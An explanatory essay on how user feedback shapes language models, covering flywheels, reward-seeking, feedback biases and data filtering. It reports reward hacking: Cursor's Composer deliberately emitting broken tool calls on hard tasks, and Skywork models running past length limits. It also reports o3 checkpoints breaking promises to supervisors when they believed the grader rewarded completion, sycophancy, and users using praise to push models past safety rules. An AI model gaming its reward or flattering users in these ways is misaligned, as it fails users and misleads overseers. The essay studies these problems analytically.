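Companies rarely train on winners alone. Ferbach and colleagues therefore studied a loop in which each round also includes data from a fixed reference set, such as human work or outputs from the original model. The average reward still rises above its starting level, but the model can't move arbitrarily far from the reference. If λ is the ratio of chosen outputs to reference data, the distance is at most

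−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

where distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The guarantee requires λ to be below 1/(K − 1), which means that the chosen outputs must make up less than 1/K of the mixture. For choices between two answers this is less than half of the data, and for Midjourney's sets of four it is less than a quarter.

In the picture experiment with the confidence reward, retraining on one third chosen outputs and two thirds real pictures kept the classes roughly even. The average reward rose and then levelled off.

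Real data limits the effect of users' choices without cancelling it, and the strength of that limit depends on how much of the training data is real. In the flattery example, suppose that half of the training data in each round comes from a fixed set of real answers, 10% of which flatter. The share of flattering answers then settles at about 12%, however many rounds the company runs. If the fixed set makes up only a tenth of the data, the share settles at about 55%.

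Later work found conditions under which this protection is weaker. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in image experiments that a limited amount of real data did not protect the model when some of the choices were malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that users' tastes stay fixed and let them drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, so the result depends on where the loop began. With enough reference data, the loop settles on the same mix of outputs from any starting point.

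All these results describe idealised models, and in the experiments a formula chose between outputs instead of users. They show what would happen if a company trained only on winners and the model fitted them perfectly. Production systems also use several reward signals and safety data, and no company would knowingly run the loop until its model produced only planes. The direction of the effect should carry over to production systems better than the speeds.

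### Choosing releases also chooses training recipes

A company that keeps users' choices out of training can still pass their preferences on to later models by building on the version they liked, even if it reuses none of that version's weights. Suppose it trains two candidates from the same base model with different recipes (the mix of examples, the relative importance of the reward signals and the training settings). One recipe has more examples by terse experts, and the other has more by warm, encouraging writers. In an A/B test, users come back more often to the warm version, so the company releases it.

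Next quarter, the team discards the old weights and starts with a new base model, but it reuses the winning recipe and tries a few variations on it. If users again prefer the warmest candidate, its recipe becomes the starting point for the following quarter. The models get warmer even though none of them trained on users' clicks, because the company uses those clicks to choose how it trains them.

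*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes an automated process with the same structure, called population-based training. An inner loop trains several models in parallel. Periodically, an outer loop compares them and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their training settings. The outer loop can spread a trait even if the inner loop never rewards it. In a company, staff act as the outer loop when they read A/B results and plan the next version.

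Selection of this kind is much less precise than training. Choosing one of four candidates conveys at most two bits of information, and choosing one of 27, the number Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, conveys just under five. A million logged preference pairs can convey up to a million bits. Selecting releases therefore can't teach a model which compliment works best in a letter to a landlord, but it can favor general warmth, because candidates can easily differ in warmth and two bits are enough to pick the warmest of four.

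This also makes a release harder to undo. The company can restore the earlier version in a day, but if the team keeps working from the winning recipe, the same trait will probably return in the next candidate.

### Whether the model is pursuing approval

Saying that users' choices give a model an "incentive" to flatter can mean either that training has given the model a disposition to flatter, or that the model represents users' approval and chooses its answers to get it.

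A rise in flattery from 10% to 43% is evidence only that the model has become more disposed to flatter, not that it has a goal. In the worked example, the whole model is one number, x, which is too simple to contain a goal. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, the model's outputs move towards the highest reward even though the model imitates a set of outputs without any information about who chose them or why.

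Tab is a less clear case. Jain supposes that the model has learned to estimate internally whether a developer will accept a suggestion, or at least whether the chance is above 25%. That estimate would be a representation of approval, and Tab's behaviour would depend on it. But this would not amount to a general goal, because Tab could use the estimate for this one decision without tending to seek acceptance in any other way.

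Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce models that primarily pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward to completing the task when it can't do both. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an AI gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward mostly strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if they already influenced what the AI did.

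Turner disputes the objection that training, because it selects for models that get a lot of reward, should produce models that pursue reward as their goal. He replies that training selects equally for everything that reliably goes along with reward. If an AI gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that pursue this as their goal. By this argument, a chatbot that gets thumbs-ups for compliments will probably develop a habit of complimenting users.

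Turner allows that a model may come to care about reward to a lesser degree. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Tab is trained this way. Other types of reinforcement learning may behave differently, and a LessWrong question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

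A more serious gap for language models is that Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model. Such a model has been trained on text about reward, graders and thumbs-up buttons before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already reason about what a grader wants, and by Turner's account, training could strengthen that reasoning.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that this happens. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores outputs.

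To measure this, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the way the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is reward-seeking. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time.

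They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader later in training.

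These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning on language models produces only habits. Turner mainly argued against the idea that models come to value reward for its own sake. The results don't show that this model does, because the test can't distinguish valuing reward for its own sake from pleasing the grader as a means to something else. The results also come from coding tasks with automated graders. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in such tasks and still rely on simple rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat.

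This distinction affects how well a data flywheel can correct flattery. If a model flatters out of habit, the company can collect examples in which plain answers win and train on those. If the model flatters because it expects users to approve, the same training may only teach it that approval now depends on something else. It would then appear fixed in every test where it correctly guessed what earns approval.

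Watching the model's answers isn't enough to tell whether it flatters out of habit or to win approval. Suppose a user mentions that compliments annoy them. A model with a strong habit might compliment them anyway, but a model that pursues approval would stop, and so would one that tries to be helpful. A version of the Højmark test could separate them. One copy of the model would read that users press thumbs-up for compliments while the company wants plain answers, and the other would read the reverse. If the model flatters out of habit, both copies should flatter about equally often, but if it pursues thumbs-ups, the first should flatter much more than the second.

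## What a user's choice measures

The user with the broken boiler clicks on answer B before sending the letter. The letter succeeds if the landlord repairs the boiler, which may take weeks. The log records only which letter looked better to the user when they clicked.

The click also records only which of the two letters on the screen the user preferred. If both cite a law that doesn't apply, the preference pair still labels one of these bad letters as chosen. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all its predictions unchanged. More pairs may show that a third letter is better, but they can't establish that any letter is good enough to send.

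Users may not be able to spot a mistake in an answer, since people often ask a chatbot about a subject such as tenancy law because they don't know it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart. Users gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Its fairly small size may be part of the reason, but it could hardly learn to recognise errors from people who hadn't noticed them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions, recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result. By that rule, a developer's verdict on code they have run deserves more trust than a tenant's verdict on legal advice they have only read.

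Meta AI users have to press and hold a message to leave a heart, and only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han and colleagues labelled all the remaining messages in their data as negative examples. Some users who left no heart disliked the answer, but others were satisfied and moved on. The reward model therefore learns what makes people react, as well as what they like. If satisfied tenants close the app to post their letter, while people who chat for company stay and leave hearts, the model will learn to favour companionable chat.

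### Four biases in Meta's production data

In a small study of Meta's social chatbots, the company kept two user signals for training, continuation and thumbs-up. Scores based on these signals largely agreed with scores from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so the signals carry information about quality. But Nie and colleagues also found four biases in users' signals.

The timing of feedback biases ratings against clarifying questions. Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. If a user asks for a letter about a tenant's broken boiler, a good first reply might be to ask whether the tenant has already reported the fault in writing. The question improves the letter, but only the letter gets a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on these ratings favours long answers over questions, and a policy trained on its scores would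 tend to write the letter at once and guess the details.

Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. The user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the click is attached to the farewell. Nie and colleagues connect this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Hearts have the same bias. In the training data that Han and colleagues used, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message, and when they trained a chatbot to get hearts, it began to say goodbye too often.

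The share of positive feedback also varies with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so a reward model can predict feedback partly by recognising the type. Suppose users rate equal numbers of answers in two types of conversation, and 90% of the ratings are positive in one and 50% in the other. A model that recognises only the type would rank a random liked answer above a random disliked one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Despite this score, it would do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same request.

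The fourth bias comes from earlier turns. Reward models trained on users' signals gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed, and too little to the quality of the latest answer. If a user has thanked the chatbot for ten answers in a row, they will probably like the eleventh too. Han and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty of knowing which message prompted the feedback when it comes at the end of a long conversation.

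The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate answer to a prompt, so a score that depends only on them can't change which candidate wins. Biases from these features mainly make the reward model look more accurate than it is. But length and farewells differ between candidates, so a bias towards them changes what the policy learns to write.

### Hearts, thumbs and coming back

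Han and colleagues wanted a signal of users' long-term satisfaction, so they checked which kinds of feedback correlated with retention. They counted a user as retained if the user was active between 8 and 14 days after their first active day. They used logistic regression to relate retention to the share of first-day answers that got a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, controlling for factors including how many prompts the user sent and how often they generated images that day.

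The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 40% chance of returning gives odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.08 multiplies those odds by 1.08, giving 0.72, or a 41.9% chance. The last column below uses 40% as an invented starting chance.

| Rise of ten percentage points in | Odds ratio for retention | Retention, starting from 40% |
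|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 41.9% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 41.2% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 38.3% |

All three results are statistically significant and in the hoped-for direction. But a rise of ten percentage points means one more heart for every ten answers, while the average is one per thousand answers. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the same relationship held at such low rates, doubling the average would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.08%.

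The regression doesn't show that hearts, or the answers that receive them, cause people to return. People who enjoy chatbots more may both leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the answers are like. Controlling for the number of prompts removes some of this difference, but people who send the same number of prompts can still differ greatly in their enthusiasm. To test for a cause, Meta would have to run an A/B test and compare how many users return.

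Even a causal effect on retention wouldn't show that users benefit. A tenant may come back within a week for another letter because the first one didn't get the boiler repaired. If it had, they might not have needed the chatbot again for months. Someone who returns every evening for company may be less lonely as a result, or may be seeing less of their friends. Each of these returns counts as a success in a retention metric. The lower retention after thumbs-down suggests that people tend to leave when they dislike the answers, but they can also keep coming back to a product that does them little good.

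### The appeal of agreeable answers

Users' feedback appears to favour pleasant answers. Han and colleagues read answers that had received hearts and found that many had a positive or encouraging tone, or ended the conversation on a positive note. Users rarely reacted positively to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores.

Praise written in the chat has a similar problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people test models, while WildChat comes from a free chatbot service and contains more everyday tasks. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests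 it could have refused.

They also scored the quality of the requests, for instance how clear and specific they were. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, which may mean that users were praising good answers to difficult, well-written requests. In LMSYS, they had the lowest, and many came from people who used praise to encourage a model to break its safety rules. Depending on the product, praise can therefore be a sign of a good answer or of a successful attack.

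Not everyone wants a cheerful chatbot, though. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their past conversations. It estimated that 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional answers, and only 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. The hearts on Meta AI came disproportionately from conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. A company that trained on hearts alone could give everyone the tone that people like in those conversations.

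Liking a warm tone is also different from preferring sycophancy, which comes at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The compliment in answer B does no harm if the letter below it is sound. Meta's users generally reacted to a single answer, so their heart reactions don't show whether they would have chosen a flattering answer over a more accurate one. The evidence is stronger for refusals, because users rewarded models for doing things the models shouldn't do. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which used thumbs ratings as a reward, is another warning. But these observations show only the direction of users' preference, so they can't provide a measured figure to replace the 60% in the earlier flattery example.

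### Asking for another answer

A user who regenerates an answer may have found a mistake in it, or may have liked it and wanted to see an alternative, especially if they asked for a story, a picture or a name. Meta's social chatbots record regenerations, but Nie and colleagues did not include regenerations among the five signals they tested.

The closest equivalent in text is a user who sends the same request again. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. It labeled 4.77% as repeating a request without adding anything and 26.51% as trying again with feedback, such as a correction or clarification. Repeats without feedback are as hard to interpret as a press of the regenerate button.

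The damage from misreading a regeneration depends on how the company records it. Suppose a user regenerates an answer for variety, and the same model writes both versions. If the company records the second as better than the first, the label will be right about half the time, which adds noise but doesn't push the model in any one direction. If the company records a thumbs-down for every regenerated answer, stories will look worse than tax advice because people like to see several stories.

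What the user does next can help explain why they regenerated an output. If they regenerate a letter three times and then copy the last version, they have probably found what they wanted. If they go back and copy the first, they were only looking at alternatives.

### Follow-up messages

A follow-up message can explain what was wrong, which a click can't do. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such explanations in 300 LMSYS conversations. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, they had 223 conversations, of which 77 contained feedback. They found 101 instances:

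| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise by about ten to one, perhaps because users may get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing by praising one. The absence of praise is therefore weak evidence about whether an answer was good.

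Finding this feedback automatically is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract it. The model flagged 134 instances, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real ones. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt and used a different model to test it on whole conversations. About 61% of what that model flagged was correct, but it found only 36% of the real feedback.

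Don-Yehiya and colleagues still used their imperfect extractions to fine-tune three models on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. Most of this gain probably came from training on any chat data, because the original models had only been pre-trained. When the researchers trained the largest model on random chat answers instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers. The feedback itself seems to have added only a few percentage points.

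Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints could help more. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs. They gave it the user's request, the first answer and the complaint, and asked for a better answer. For comparison, they also had it answer the request from scratch. Even when the reward model scoring the answers saw the complaint, it preferred the answer that used the complaint only 48% of the time. This fell to 19% when it saw only the request.

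Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned smaller models on answers that used complaints from WildChat. The Vicuna model's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.86 with these answers and to only 6.38 with answers written from scratch. On the longer and more complex tasks of WildBench, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the answers that used complaints, but rose to 28.0 with answers written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model less faithful to clear instructions.

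In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied that the problem lay in the automated judges. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback explaining the error. The feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, produced smaller gains of 3.4 percentage points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

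They then took the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed the error, and asked another strong model which version was better. For the large model's answers, the judge chose the corrected version only 54.6% of the time. It often favoured changes in style, and it did worst on errors that the large model couldn't fix without help. A company that uses such a judge to choose which user feedback to train on may therefore discard the feedback it most needs.

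The same test on complaints from real conversations is less convincing. The share of complaints resolved rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But a complaint counted as resolved if the new answer addressed it, which is much easier for a model that has read the complaint. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automated check on these cases. The reply doesn't overturn the WildBench result, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. However, GPT-4 judged the WildBench answers, so some of the apparent harm could come from the judge.

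Part of the disagreement may come from complaints that are correct but apply to only one person. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is the right answer for that user, but not a better answer for everyone who asks for pasta. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify complaints this way, and it marked only 47.9% as ones that should apply to all users who ask the same question. This helps explain why the reward model in the earlier study gave low scores to answers based on complaints when it was given only the original request.

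Jin and colleagues tried to address this problem by including a summary of each user's preferences in training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they used complaints to rewrite faulty solutions and trained a model to prefer the rewritten versions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated and complained only about steps that human annotators had already marked as wrong, so the experiment tested what a model can learn from accurate complaints, and real users are sometimes wrong.

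Two methods from 2026 use follow-up messages without asking for a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the model's own understanding of the reply. If y_i is a word (or part of a word) in the model's answer to x, and o is the user's follow-up, the training signal for that word is

log π(y_i | x, o, earlier words) − log π(y_i | x, earlier words)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and objects. With the objection in its context, the model would give the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them falls from 80% to 20%, its signal is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely. The signal identifies which words to change, whereas a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, but it works only if the model interprets the objection correctly.

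*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes using a model to turn users' follow-ups into instructions for a better answer. The model must ignore small talk and new questions. It may return nothing if the user is satisfied but makes no specific suggestion, which avoids treating politeness as evidence of quality.

Politeness can also hide a failure. A user who says "thanks, I'll sort it out myself" has given up, but a model could easily misclassify the message as praise. *Learning through Discernment* suggests looking at what people do, because a shopper who politely gives up still doesn't buy anything. Later actions, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, can also reveal problems the user couldn't see at first. The paper cautions that behaviour is a biased signal too, and leaves open whether the approach would work over a long period.

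### The case against relying on annotators

Annotators' judgments also have problems. Han and colleagues argue that researchers define what annotators should prefer, while real users have goals and circumstances that annotators may not share. The tenant choosing between the two boiler letters may know that this landlord ignores long emails. An annotator comparing them doesn't know the landlord and won't be left without heat if the letter fails.

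Users' requests are also more varied than those in annotated datasets. Jin and colleagues sampled 500 requests each from WildChat and two annotated datasets, and measured how much the requests within each sample differed. WildChat scored 0.865, while the annotated sets scored 0.751 and 0.848. The small gap between WildChat and the more varied annotated set suggests that a company can close much of the difference by choosing its annotation tasks carefully.

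Annotators have a harder time representing users who disagree with one another. In the WildChat summaries, 49.9% of users preferred long, informative answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones, so an annotation guideline that requires either style will be wrong for many users.

Annotators disagree too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge which answer in each pair was more engaging. They then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a randomly chosen annotator's label for every pair. On a test set of unanimous judgments, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 70.9% and 71.0%, up from 66.8% without this training. The second model's training data included many contested labels, but the disagreements seem to have largely averaged out.

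More data can average out random disagreement in users' choices, but it can't remove a bias that most users share. If people tend to give their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, another million ratings will only reinforce the reward model's high scores for farewells. Annotators who follow the same guidelines can also share a bias, but it is often a different one, so a company that collects both kinds of judgment can look for answers on which they conflict. If tenants love a letter that annotators rate poorly, someone has to read it to find out whether the annotators missed something about the tenants' situation or the tenants just enjoyed being complimented.

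## Filtering: which choices are let into training

Before a company trains on a user's choice, it decides whether to keep the record. It may drop a conversation that contains a street address, duplicates many others or seems broken. Even this routine cleaning can change what the model learns. If the company trains the model with rewards and penalties, the outputs it drops receive neither, so the filter is part of the reward.

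### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, works by calling tools, such as those that read a file or run a terminal command. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which seems reasonable, since an invalid call doesn't run the tool and so gives the user little to judge. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

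A small calculation shows why discarding them had this effect. Suppose that a solved task earns a reward of 1, a failed task earns −1, and Composer solves a given task with probability p. Trying the task then earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A discarded example adds nothing to the weight update, so discarding it has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. If success earns +1 and failure earns −1, a broken tool call that gets discarded earns more on average than attempting the task whenever the chance of success, p, is below 50%. At p = 20%, an attempt earns −0.6 on average. Cursor's Tab model learns when to show no suggestion from the same kind of arithmetic, but a developer is often glad to see no suggestion, whereas a broken call leaves their task undone.

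Now suppose Composer gets 100 tasks. It can solve 90% of the 60 easy ones and 20% of the 40 hard ones.

| On the hard tasks, Composer | Tasks solved | Success rate in the kept data | Total reward if broken calls are dropped | Total reward if broken calls earn −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | 62 | 62% | 24 | 24 |
| Emits broken calls | 54 | 90% | 48 | 8 |

With the filter, breaking the calls doubles the total reward, although users get eight fewer tasks solved. In the kept data alone, the success rate also rises from 62% to 90%. Once broken calls earn −1, trying a task has a higher expected reward than breaking the call, even if the chance of success is only 5%.

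Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened. They describe Composer as breaking calls deliberately, but the calculation doesn't require intent. If Composer has some internal estimate of how hard a task is, training will strengthen the link between hard tasks and broken calls.

The filter would have had the opposite effect if Cursor had trained Composer only to imitate successful sessions. Imitation makes the model more likely to produce whatever the company keeps, so leaving out broken calls makes them rarer. Leaving out an output prevents it from becoming rarer only if the company penalises the alternatives.

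### Testing the effect on cut-off answers

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on a similar problem. The researchers trained a model on maths problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. If an answer exceeded the limit, it was cut off before reaching a result and earned nothing. The model's overall accuracy is

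share of answers finished × accuracy of the finished answers

The researchers wanted training to improve the second factor, so they tried leaving out the cut-off answers. The accuracy of finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The report says this was apparently "a form of reward hacking". In the Composer example, the same formula gives 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

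Penalising cut-off answers also had a side effect. In the first 100 steps, the model mostly learned to write shorter answers, and the accuracy of those it finished dropped sharply before starting to recover. But when later allowed 32,000 tokens, the model trained with penalties matched the others' accuracy with fewer tokens, and the researchers kept the penalties.

Some failures may still be worth dropping. *DAPO* (2025) points out that penalising a cut-off answer can punish sound reasoning for being long. It proposes a graded penalty that starts a little below the length limit and grows steadily to −1. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also warns that penalising cut-off answers can add noise, but found that it worked better than dropping them in the final stage of training, when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

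Other developers of AI agents have had trouble with malformed tool calls. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), the software at first returned an error message and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, small models often collapsed into making many malformed calls. The researchers then ended the attempt at the first malformed call and treated it as a violation. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that lenient grading of invalid tool use contributed to repeated collapses in reward. Training stabilized after several fixes, including a reward of zero for malformed calls, but it is hard to tell how much each fix helped. Neither project relied on users' choices, so the problem isn't specific to user feedback.

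*ClawGym II* (2026) discards malformed calls in a safer way. When the model makes one, the agent software has it try again, and training uses the branch that continues furthest. The model can't escape a hard task by making a malformed call, because the task continues and still gets a reward at the end. But this procedure doesn't directly discourage malformed calls.

With any filter, it matters whether the model can influence what gets dropped. A model can't change a user's privacy settings, but it can break a tool call, run past a length limit or, as Composer also learned to do, put off a risky edit. The same concern applies when a company uses another model to screen out manipulative answers.

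### How Meta selects conversations

Nie and colleagues describe how Meta selects a sample of its social chatbots' conversations in three phases.

The first phase filters for privacy and safety. Models and fixed rules detect high-risk identifiers to keep identifying information from annotators and out of training runs. Dropping a letter that contains a tenant's address protects the tenant, but probably also leaves Meta with fewer examples of practical, personal matters that involve names and addresses.

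The second phase removes near-duplicates. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Meta groups the prompts by their embeddings and prunes those that are close together. If 10,000 people open with much the same greeting, Meta drops most of those conversations. Common requests therefore count for much less in training than their share of use, and unusual ones count for more.

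In the third phase, Meta adjusts the mix of conversations. No character may supply more than 3% of them, so if a character accounts for 12% of the traffic, each of its conversations has only a quarter of the average chance of being kept. At least 10% of the sample must be first turns, because Meta considers first impressions critical. Meta also adjusts the sample by language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and prompt quality and difficulty, matching the original traffic for some of these and setting its own targets for others.

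These targets can go wrong if Meta measures them badly. A standard way to find difficult prompts is to pick those where the model's answers get low reward-model scores. But Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations generally got lower scores, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

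Meta also drops pairs of answers from its reward model's training data if they differ too much in length or number of emojis. If annotators choose a 240-word letter to the landlord over an 80-word one, the reward model might learn that length is good, which it can't learn from pairs of equal length.

The filter also discards cases in which the longer letter was better because it included more useful facts. A reward model trained only on comparisons between letters of similar length has little basis for scoring one three times as long, which the policy might later write.

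A company can add examples instead of removing them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in reward models to their training data and found that the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of the test comparisons. Training the models further on pairs constructed to counteract the biases reduced the average disagreement by 6.9%.

### Watching for changes in style

Meta also monitors stylistic features of the answers, such as whether they contain the phrase "I feel like" or how many emojis they have. It compares these features in chosen and rejected answers, and in the answers that rejection sampling keeps and discards. If "I feel like" appeared in 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones, the reward model could learn to score answers higher for containing it. Meta also checks the policy's answers after each training stage to find out which stage changed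 them.

This monitoring covers only the features someone has thought to measure, and it doesn't always prevent problems. Emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12 of Meta's model. Nie and colleagues noticed the rise partly because engagement had fallen with version 12. They changed the annotation guidelines and the training data, and emoji use fell over the next three versions.

Meta sometimes edits an example and keeps it. Its chatbots overused certain phrases, with "OMG" at 4.14% and "LOL" at 3.3%. Meta built a program to remove such phrases from the examples the model imitates and from the conversations used as prompts in reinforcement learning. Repeated phrases fell by 60% in live traffic. Some answers also repeated themselves until they hit the token limit. Meta's fixes included a penalty for long responses, and these loops became 57.8% less common.

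### Two filters that achieved little

Han and colleagues' reward model, which predicts hearts, was biased against appropriate refusals. They used a small safety classifier to filter out training examples that taught this bias, but this reduced it only marginally. They decided against heavy filtering, kept the adversarial examples and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

The paper doesn't explain why the filter did so little. One possible reason is that some of the bias came from records that looked harmless individually. If a user asks for something harmful, gets a polite refusal and leaves no heart, the record contains a safe answer without a heart. A classifier that looks for unsafe content would normally keep that record, but thousands like it would teach the reward model that refusals don't get hearts.

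Meta's second disappointing result was a rise in emojis. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't raise an answer's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues blame the earlier turns of the conversations used as prompts. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so a chatbot whose previous messages contain emojis is likely to use more of them. Meta therefore began cleaning the prompts as well.

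The experiment shows that hiding a feature from the reward model isn't enough to stop it spreading, but is weaker evidence about the cause. Copying earlier turns explains why the model uses emojis, but not fully why their number more than doubled during training. Although the reward model never saw the emojis, it might have favoured excited wording that tends to come with them. Repeating the run with emojis removed from the earlier turns would help separate the two explanations.

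### Whose choices are missing

Some users' choices never reach these filters. Companies generally exclude users who have opted out of training, and several also exclude business customers by default. Many other users allow training but never rate an answer.

The last group can be very large. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. At Meta AI's rate of about one heart per thousand messages, collecting 100,000 hearts takes around 100 million messages.

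A few enthusiasts could supply most of the hearts. Suppose everyone sends the same number of messages, and 2% of users give a heart to one message in 25, while the rest give one to one message in 5,000. The overall rate is then close to one in a thousand, but about 80% of the hearts come from the 2%. Collecting more hearts wouldn't make the data more representative. Meta could limit the number of hearts it uses from each person, much as it caps each character, but it would still know little about the people who never leave one.

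Signals such as whether a user continues the conversation also cover users who rarely give explicit feedback, but they are harder to interpret. They don't cover people who have opted out. If Meta has too few conversations in one language, it can give more weight to those it has, but it can't reweight conversations it never receives.

Collecting more data can help a lot when a group already uses a system but is served badly. Meta's chatbots sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model was biased towards such replies. Meta added training examples based on these failures and collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

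### Dishonest feedback

Some users who give feedback are careless or malicious. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of finding such "trolls". They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users with about ten messages each. Crowdworkers supplied the messages and the original labels, and the researchers added the trolling.

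With only honest users, the classifier had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the rate rose to 31%. Removing all the wrong labels and no others would have lowered it only to 8%, because the classifier would have had less data to learn from.

To find the wrong labels, Ju and colleagues trained models on part of the data and had them predict the labels of the rest. They then tried three ways of using the disagreements:

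| What they removed | Error rate with trolls | Error rate with honest users only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 4% |
| Every label that the model disagreed with | 19% | 5% |
| All data from users with many disagreements | 23% | 6% |
| Both, with the limits adjusted | 12% | 5% |

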